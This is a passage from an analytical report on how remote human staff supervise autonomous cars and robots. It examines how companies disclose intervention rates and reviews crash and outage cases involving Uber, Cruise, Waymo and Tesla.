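On 3 February 2026, Senator Markey wrote to seven companies about their remote staff, complaining that companies had disclosed little about how often these staff intervene or how many vehicles each one looks after (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). He asked for the number of remote sessions per mile or per trip, and the share of sessions in which human input changed the vehicle's plan. All seven companies withheld both numbers, which would have made an intervention rate much easier to estimate.

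Interiano (2026) explains in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that Aurora's driverless lorries send a "trigger" when they need human judgement, for example at an unusual road closure. A specialist then gives advice but can't steer or brake. If nobody answers, the lorry should carry out a safe manoeuvre such as pulling off the motorway.

Waymo answered on 17 February and Tesla on 26 March.

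| | Waymo | Tesla |
|---|---|---|
| Remote assistants on duty | About 70 worldwide at any time | Not given |
| Location | Arizona, Michigan and two cities in the Philippines | Austin and Palo Alto |
| Who starts a session | The vehicle | The vehicle or a passenger |
| Time to answer a request | "A matter of seconds" on average | Not given |
| Remote driving | None, apart from an emergency tool for moving a stopped car at 2 mph | As a last resort, at up to 10 mph |

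If a Waymo car stops beside the hard shoulder of a fast road, a specially trained member of the company's US team can use an emergency tool to prompt it to roll onto the shoulder. Waymo says nobody has used the tool outside training. Tesla staff can first suggest a path, change the destination or nudge the car a short distance. They may take direct control only if those options have failed and the car is stationary when they start.

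Waymo and Tesla both describe something very close to request-only supervision. Waymo's letter says that its assistants do not watch vehicles to spot when one needs help. Tesla's arrangement is stricter, because its staff monitor a queue of requests and can connect only to the vehicle that software assigns them. A Tesla operator who suspected that a car had gone wrong without asking for help would apparently have no way to look. Zoox's position is less clear, because it says that its staff monitor the fleet but are not "in the loop" until a car asks for help. Whether they could notice and correct a mistake before the car asks depends on what that monitoring involves.

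#### Requests, answers and changed plans

A request rate would be hard to interpret. According to Waymo's letter, its cars sometimes request a second opinion even when they could confidently proceed, and they resolve the vast majority of questions before an assistant replies. Suppose a fleet sends 1,000 requests, the cars resolve 900 themselves, and assistants answer the other 100, changing the car's plan in 40 cases. The company could report 1,000, 100 or 40 interventions. By the broad definition used since the start, only the 40 clearly count, because in the other cases no human action changed what the car did.

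Waymo argues that the raw number of requests is therefore irrelevant to how well the system performs. That is a fair objection to publishing the 1,000 alone, but it doesn't explain withholding the 40, for which Waymo cites trade secrets. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, objects that such numbers aren't comparable without a standard definition and could mislead. This is true, but a company can publish its counting rule along with its count.

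Motional came closest to reporting a trend. About 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 concerned unusual stationary obstacles, and by 2026 the share had fallen to about 6%. Motional credits better lane changes and other ways of avoiding obstacles. The falling share doesn't show whether people are intervening less. For every 100 interactions in 2022, there would be about 11 in 2026 if the number unrelated to obstacles had stayed the same, but about 1,500 if the number concerning obstacles had.

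#### How long a vehicle waits

The companies were more willing to discuss latency, the time a signal takes to travel between vehicle and operator. Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for staff in the United States and 250 for staff in the Philippines. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Senator Edward J. Markey's office, presents this difference as a safety risk. It also cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, but acknowledges that nobody has established a limit for remote assistance.

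Latency matters less for remote assistance than for remote driving. If a reply takes five seconds, an extra tenth of a second changes little, provided the car keeps checking its surroundings and rejects outdated advice. But a car driven remotely at 10 mph travels 1.3 metres during a 300-millisecond delay. Tesla, which allows its staff to drive remotely at that speed, gave no latency figure.

The letters don't include wait times for the slowest requests. Waymo's average of a few seconds could still include occasional waits of several minutes, since queues form when many cars request help at once. California's new rules require a company to respond to first responders within 30 seconds but set no limit for requests from its cars.

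### Vehicles per operator

Since companies don't publish request rates, investors and journalists often look at how many vehicles each remote operator covers. The Swedish trade paper Elektroniktidningen (2026) reports several of these ratios, drawing on the newsletter AV Market Strategist.

| Company | Vehicles per operator | Where the number comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 43 | Outside estimate by the newsletter |
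| WeRide, 2025 | 40 | Company statement on an earnings call |
| WeRide, a year earlier | 10 | Company statement |
| WeRide in Saudi Arabia | 3 | Reported by the paper, original source unclear |
| Pony.ai | 20 | The newsletter's figure, apparently from an earnings call |

Waymo treats its own ratio as confidential. The newsletter divided Waymo's fleet by the number of operators on duty, and Waymo's published figures of 3,000 vehicles and about 70 assistants do give 43 vehicles per assistant. But some of those vehicles are always parked or charging. The fleet drives four million miles a week, or about 24,000 miles an hour, so if a taxi averages 15 mph including stops, about 1,600 are on the road at once, or 23 per assistant. The 70 assistants also include the team that deals with collisions and towing, so the ratio for those answering ordinary requests would be somewhat higher.

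A ratio resembles fan-out, but it records how many vehicles a company has chosen to assign. It says little about how often those vehicles need help, because that also depends on how long each answer takes and how busy the staff are. Seventy people on duty around the clock make 11,760 working hours a week. Two sets of assumptions show how much room this leaves:

| Time per answer | Share of time spent answering | Answers per week | Miles per answer |
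|---|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds | 50% | About 706,000 | 6 |
| 2 minutes | 10% | About 35,000 | 113 |

The rates in the two rows differ by a factor of 20, but the ratio is 43 in both. Neither row describes what Waymo's staff actually do, and the true figures could fall outside both.

WeRide's rise from 10 vehicles per operator to 40 could therefore mean that its cars need help less often, that its staff answer faster, that its cars wait longer, or that it started with far more people than it needed. Its ratio of 3 in Saudi Arabia suggests that the figure depends heavily on where and how a service operates. Elektroniktidningen acknowledges that local conditions differ but still treats the ratio as a measure of how mature the technology is. The ratio is better evidence of operating cost, which was the newsletter's main question.

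### Tesla's unsupervised miles

On an earnings call in July 2026, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 unsupervised miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Even taken at face value, this record rules out only fairly high accident rates. By the statistical rule used earlier for trials without accidents, the true rate could be as high as one per 127,000 miles, at 95% confidence.

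Tesla has since announced, on 3 September, that its total had passed one million unsupervised miles (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*). If all of those miles were free of notable incidents, the limit would improve to one per 334,000 miles. But James gives no incident count for the additional miles and notes that Tesla has released no detailed safety or disengagement data.

The total also combines Austin, where the service began in June 2025, with Dallas, Houston, Miami, Orlando and Tampa. Tesla hasn't said how many miles it drove in each city. If the million miles were split evenly among the six, zero events in any one city would rule out only rates above one per 56,000 miles. A few thousand miles in a newly opened city would provide almost no evidence about the rate there.

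In the claim, "unsupervised" means that there is no safety monitor in the car. According to Tesla's letter to Senator Markey, remote staff still answer requests from such cars, so the miles reflect the combined performance of the software and those people. "Notable" could cover any crash or only those with injuries. A crash while remote staff were driving might be left out either because Tesla didn't consider it notable or because the mile didn't count as unsupervised.

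Even with a precise definition, the claim wouldn't give an intervention rate, because a million miles without a serious accident could include ten requests for help or a hundred thousand. Assessing deaths and injuries would in any case take hundreds of millions of miles, and sometimes billions, according to a report by the research organisation RAND that Consumer Watchdog quotes. By James's account, Waymo claims more than 200 million miles with only passengers on board, which would at least reach the lower end of that range.

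### Pavement delivery robots and the missing data

Neither of these public records includes pavement delivery robots like the one in the running example. California's reports cover automated vehicles on public roads, and Senator Markey wrote to companies that operate or develop cars, shuttles and lorries.

The size of a delivery fleet is a poor substitute for intervention records. If each of Serve Robotics' 2,000 robots in 20 cities needed one visit a week from field staff, those staff would make about 14 visits per city per day. At one visit a month, they would make about three. The fleet's size is consistent with either rate, and neither count would include requests that remote staff resolved or robots that passers-by freed before company staff arrived.

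The seven road-vehicle companies have not published how many requests their vehicles send per mile, how many of those requests people answer, what share of the answers change a vehicle's plan, or how long the longest waits are. A delivery company would also need to report field visits. All of these numbers could come from logs that companies already keep. Waymo, for instance, says it records every interaction between an assistant and a vehicle.

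Mistakes that a robot makes without asking for help are harder to count. A company could have people review randomly chosen video, including hours in which the robot reported nothing. If reviewers watched 1,000 hours of this video and found three unreported wrong turns, the estimated rate would be one per 333 hours, with a 95% interval of about one per 114 hours to one per 1,600 hours.

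## Accidents and breakdowns where operators rarely acted

After an accident, investigators can often reconstruct mistakes that would not appear in any intervention log, because they can examine the vehicle's sensor data and video and interview the people involved. They can locate the failure by asking whether the robot detected the problem, whether it asked for help, whether a person responded in time, and whether the response was right. Request-only supervision needs all four steps to succeed, while a person who monitors the robot continuously can make up for a failure in the first two.

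### Tempe, 2018: a silent car and a distracted driver

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, and a test driver sat behind the wheel to watch the road and correct its mistakes. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and a camera that filmed the driver.

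| Seconds before impact | Car | Test driver |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the pedestrian by radar and classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between "vehicle", "other" and "bicycle" | Still looking down |
| 1.5 | Detects an object partly in its lane and plans to steer round it | Still looking down |
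| 1.2 | Recognises an emergency but holds off braking and gives no alert | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Automation disengages | Turns the steering wheel |

The car had detected something almost six seconds before the crash but took more than four seconds to identify the danger. Uber's designers hadn't allowed for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, so the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded her previous positions, so it couldn't detect that she was crossing the road. It predicted instead that she would stay still or travel along the next lane.

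Going by the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from her when it recognised the emergency, and it needed at least 27 metres to stop at the hardest braking Uber allowed. Uber had also programmed a one-second delay before any emergency braking, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard or the driver time to take over. But it began without an alert, so the driver got 0.2 seconds of warning, while people in the takeover experiments took an average of 2.72 seconds to respond.

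Even an alert 1.2 seconds before impact would have been too late for most drivers. An alert at 5.2 seconds, when the classification first changed, would have left enough time. However, a car that sounded an alert at every change of classification might do so constantly.

About 19 minutes before the crash, on the same trip, the car alerted the driver that the automation was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. One quick response doesn't prove much about her attention, but it fits the experimental finding that people respond well to a clear signal and poorly to a rare event without one. She spent 34% of the time looking down while the car was moving, once for 26.5 seconds, and looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash.

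The NTSB gives the operator's failure to monitor the road as the probable cause of the crash, and says an attentive driver would likely have had time to avoid it or reduce its force. It also calls her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, which Uber had done too little to counter. The company's test cars had covered that route about 50,000 times. Less than five months before the crash, Uber had gone from two people to one in each test car, according to Fortune (2019).

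Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in collision warning and emergency braking while its own software was driving. The NTSB's report describes simulations of 20 variations of the crash with Volvo's system on. The car avoided the pedestrian in 17 of them and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. After the crash, Uber left Volvo's system on and changed its own software to keep an object's history when its classification changes. Uber told investigators that the new software would have started braking more than four seconds before impact.

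An intervention log could make the end of this trip look like a success, because the driver turned the wheel 0.18 seconds after the alert, which would count as an extremely fast response to a request. More likely she was reacting to the pedestrian, whom she could have seen when she looked up, and the log should then record an operator correction. Neither entry would show that she acted far too late.

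### San Francisco, 2023: harm from a safe stop

Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran driverless taxis in San Francisco without anyone continuously watching each car. On 2 October 2023, a human-driven Nissan hit a woman who was crossing against the signal and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) uses two investigations that Cruise had commissioned to reconstruct what happened next.

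| Seconds from impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| −0.78 | The woman enters the car's lane about 6.5 metres ahead. Braking at once would have avoided her. |
| −0.25 | The car sends commands to brake and steer. |
| 0 | The car hits her at 18.6 mph. Its software identifies a side impact. |
| 1.78 | The car stops with her underneath. |
| 1.83 | The car starts to pull over, dragging her. |
| Within 5 | Remote staff in Arizona connect to the car's video and audio. |
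| 5.8 | The software responds to a slipping wheel by slowing the car. |
| 8.8 | The car comes to rest about 6 metres from where it first stopped. |

The car's software detected the collision but misclassified it as a side impact. Leaving the traffic lane can be sensible after a side impact, so the car pulled over to reach a minimal risk condition, which added to the woman's injuries. The car's side camera showed her feet and lower legs throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and didn't identify or track them.

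The car could have dragged her up to 30 metres. It stopped sooner because her body made a wheel slip and the software detected that the car wasn't moving as it should. A fairly crude check on the car's own motion therefore limited harm that the more sophisticated object recognition had missed, which supports Bainbridge's advice to monitor unusual movements.

#### What remote staff could see and do

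Remote staff couldn't have prevented the second movement, because the car stood still for only a twentieth of a second. If one of them had connected after five seconds and taken the average 2.72 seconds to respond, a stop command would have arrived about a second before the car stopped anyway.

The evidence of what the remote staff saw is second-hand. Cruise (2024) filed a report by its law firm, Quinn Emanuel, with a state regulator. The report quotes a Cruise employee's notes from interviews with remote staff. One staff member had seen the "ped flung onto hood of AV" and heard the bumps, and another had seen the car already pulling over. Quinn Emanuel learned of these two people only after mass layoffs at Cruise, and neither gave it an interview. Koopman concludes that the remote team seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately. The notes don't quite establish this, because someone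 could see the collision and the later movement without realising that the woman was under the car.

Whatever the remote team knew took hours to reach the rest of the company. Shortly before 1 a.m., Cruise posted a press release that didn't mention the dragging. An engineer who had looked at data from the remote assistance centre sent the first message telling staff across the company about the dragging at 3:45 a.m., more than six hours after the crash. In meetings with regulators later that day, Cruise played or tried to play the full video but didn't point out the dragging, and poor internet connections hampered some of the showings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permit three weeks later.

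Koopman argues that a car that has probably just hit a pedestrian and lost track of her should not move again until a remote person approves. German law similarly requires a vehicle that needs a decision to stop before asking for one. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a student, who reported minor injuries. According to NTSB (2026), a remote assistant called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb, where it stayed until the police arrived. This is close to what Koopman recommends. Investigators haven't yet determined the cause of the collision.

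If cars stopped and waited for approval after every unexplained bump, they would block traffic far more often, even though most of the bumps would be harmless.

### Austin, 2026: a good question and a wrong answer

An autonomous car can detect a problem, stop and ask for help, and still do the wrong thing because of the answer it receives. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes such a case in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026.

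A school bus had stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo car coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop for it. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out. Five human-driven vehicles also passed the bus illegally. There was no crash.

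In this case, the car was already doing what the law required, and the assistant's help made it do the wrong thing. The NTSB hasn't explained the assistant's mistake, but a poor image, haste or the other vehicles driving past could all have contributed.

The car's software could have combined the answer with its own evidence. Suppose it had judged it 90% likely that the signals were active, and that assistants answer this kind of question wrongly 1% of the time. The answer would then have lowered that probability from 90% to about 8%. With the costs used earlier for crossing a road, a chance of failure above 0.22% justified asking for help, so by that standard the car should have asked again.

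A second "No" from another assistant would reduce the probability to 0.09%, but only if the two assistants made mistakes independently. Two people looking at the same unclear picture might both get it wrong. Waiting instead would add little delay, because a school bus normally moves off within a few minutes.

According to The Star's *NTSB says Waymo robotaxis illegally passed stopped school buses in new incidents* (2026), Texas officials said that Waymo's cars had already illegally passed school buses at least 19 times since the start of the school year. In December 2025 the company recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software. The January car did stop, so the software may have improved, but the problem continued. Investigators are also looking at a passing on 14 January and another on 25 March. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving a Waymo vehicle* (2026) reported the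 March incident.

The assistant's mistake would have been hard to find in a log of remote sessions, because the car requested help, a person answered, and the car drove on, as in a successful session. But the school bus had cameras for recording vehicles that fail to stop, so there was evidence of the mistake outside the company.

### Crashes with a remote driver in control

Federal crash data list two crashes, in July 2025 and January 2026, of Tesla vehicles that were being driven remotely. In such crashes the intervention itself failed, whatever made it necessary. If Tesla was already following the rules it later described to Senator Markey, both cars were stationary before a person started driving them.

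Two crashes don't show whether remote driving is dangerous, because Tesla hasn't published how often its staff drive remotely. The rate would be one crash in 500 sessions if there had been 1,000 sessions, but one in 50,000 if there had been 100,000. Remote drivers also handle the situations that the software and the remote assistants couldn't resolve, so comparing their crash rate with the software's would be unfair to them.

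A crash during an intervention doesn't prove that the person should have left the vehicle alone. NTSB's Tempe report lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars. In one, an oncoming vehicle entered the test car's lane, and the driver took over to avoid it but steered into a parked car. The intervention caused that collision but may well have prevented a worse one.

### San Francisco, 2025: many cars with the same question

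On 20 December 2025, a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes they also ask a remote assistant to confirm that they may go, and wait for an answer.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but that a concentrated spike in requests created a backlog. According to Waymo's later filing with California's utilities regulator (Waymo, 2026), its cars had detected dark signals from noon without notable trouble, but at about 5 p.m. requests rose well above normal and answers slowed down. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. The Voice of San Francisco reported that a Waymo manager told city supervisors the company hadn't suspended service immediately because its protocol is to get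 riders safely to their destinations.

#### Counting the stoppages

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars operated in the affected area and had 1,593 stoppages, an average of almost two per car. The regulator defines a stoppage as a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) and a summary by the county transport authority, SFCTA (2026), both describe more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but that figure appears to be the number of stoppages, not cars.

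The figure of 1,593 may also overstate how many cars needed help. Waymo says that some stops had other causes, such as congestion, and that only an expert review of each stop could show whether the car needed remote assistance. In over 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo told KQED that its roadside staff or tow trucks retrieved cars 62 times and that first responders moved two cars.

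*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports that first responders moved at least four cars, and that busy staff probably left many incidents unrecorded. A stopped Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters on two calls. Another blocked a public transport vehicle, delaying it by 41 minutes.

People outside the cars noticed these problems immediately but couldn't get them corrected. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times, and one call lasted 53 minutes, mostly on hold. SFCTA reports that Waymo blamed the slow hotline on the same surge in requests. The hotline thus failed at the same time as the channel for the cars' own requests. Six months earlier, during another emergency, dispatchers had already needed five calls totalling 38 minutes and got no effective response until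 the mayor stepped in.

#### Why the requests overwhelmed the staff

The average workload doesn't seem to explain the backlog. If all 7,000 crossings had needed an answer and each answer had taken two minutes, the total would have been about 233 hours of work. That would have kept about 21 assistants busy for the 11 hours from noon, and Waymo has about 70 on duty worldwide.

The timing of the requests explains the delays better. If all 829 cars had asked for help at once and all 70 assistants had been free to serve San Francisco, each assistant would have had about 12 cars to help. At two minutes per car, the last car would have waited 22 minutes for help to begin. The real peak was surely less extreme, but the assistants also had other cities to look after. Stopped cars add to congestion, which can prompt other cars to ask for help. Waymo's accounts don't include the number of requests,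 so outsiders can't check how much each factor mattered.

Koopman told Fortune (2025) that this looked like an "operational management failure" and not a software failure in the cars. That seems right in that the cars did what Waymo had designed them to do. But having them wait at the junction for an answer that might take many minutes was also a design decision.

A paused car may not have reached a safe stop. Under the standard definition of a minimal risk condition, "a stable, stopped condition" could include standing in front of an ambulance. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues that the definition needs a minimum requirement, citing the stops in junctions and traffic lanes. He would accept that a vehicle is Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for help.

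#### What Waymo changed

Waymo now has an internal alert for sudden increases in requests from its cars about dark traffic lights, and it can mark a region as having a power cut. Cars at dark lights in a marked region "don't even need to reach out to remote assistance", according to a company manager quoted in ABC7 News' *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage* (2026). Waymo also told city supervisors that it had improved staffing for major incidents, but it wouldn't say how many people it had added.

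There's a good reason for the drop in requests in this case, though fewer requests could also mean that the cars take more chances. A car that can't see a lit signal may be facing a dark one, or it may have failed to detect a red light. If 1 signal in 1,000 is normally dark and the car misses 1 lit signal in 10,000, the probability that it has missed a lit signal is about 9%. If half the signals in the area are dark, that falls to 0.01%. The message about the power cut therefore gives the car much the same information it would otherwise request from a person.

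The remedy works for power cuts but may not help with the next problem that affects many cars at once. An earthquake could damage roads, lights and the mobile network at the same time, and marking the region wouldn't identify which streets were still passable.

### What case reports can establish

| Case | Did the robot detect the problem? | Did it ask? | Did a person respond in time? | Was the response right? |
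|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tempe | Too late, 1.2 seconds before impact | Alert 0.2 seconds before impact | No | Too late to matter |
| Cruise | Only partly: it misread the collision | It moved without waiting for an answer | Staff connected after it had started moving | No effective response was possible |
| Austin school bus | It was unsure, and stopped | Yes | Yes, while the car was waiting | No |
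| Tesla remote driving | Not established | Not established | A person was driving | The car crashed under that person's control |
| San Francisco power cut | Yes | Yes | Often not | Over 96% of long stops ended with the car driving on |

One well-documented case is enough to show how a failure can happen. The Cruise timeline shows that faster remote staff would not have helped, because nobody could have acted within a twentieth of a second. The Austin case shows that answering a robot's request in time doesn't guarantee a safe outcome.

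A case report is much weaker evidence about remedies, because investigators know in hindsight which signals mattered. In Tempe, the changing classification was an early sign of danger. To judge whether it would make a useful alert, engineers would need data from ordinary trips on how often classifications change when nothing is wrong.

Case reports can't give failure rates either. Dividing one death by the 50,000 times Uber's cars had covered the route would be misleading, because investigators looked up that number only after the crash. On a route picked at random, they would probably have found no deaths. Cruise's crash was its first pedestrian injury in more than five million miles, but that mileage was also counted up to a point chosen because a crash had just happened.

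Most successful interventions are never reported publicly. The Tempe driver's three-second takeover appears in a federal report only because she was in a fatal crash 19 minutes later. If a Waymo assistant had correctly identified a hundred stopped school buses, no investigator would have written about them. The cases also all involve cars, which US agencies investigate and regulate closely. Investigators would probably not write a report about a delivery robot that strayed into a cycle lane and caused no injury.

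The school-bus passings come closest to allowing a failure rate to be calculated, since cameras on the buses can record a passing whether or not anyone is hurt. The calculation still lacks the number of times Waymo's cars met a stopped school bus. If there had been 1,000 such encounters by the time of the recall, the 19 known passings would mean a failure rate of at least 1.9%. With 10,000 encounters, it would be at least 0.19%. Waymo could probably work out the number from its own recordings.
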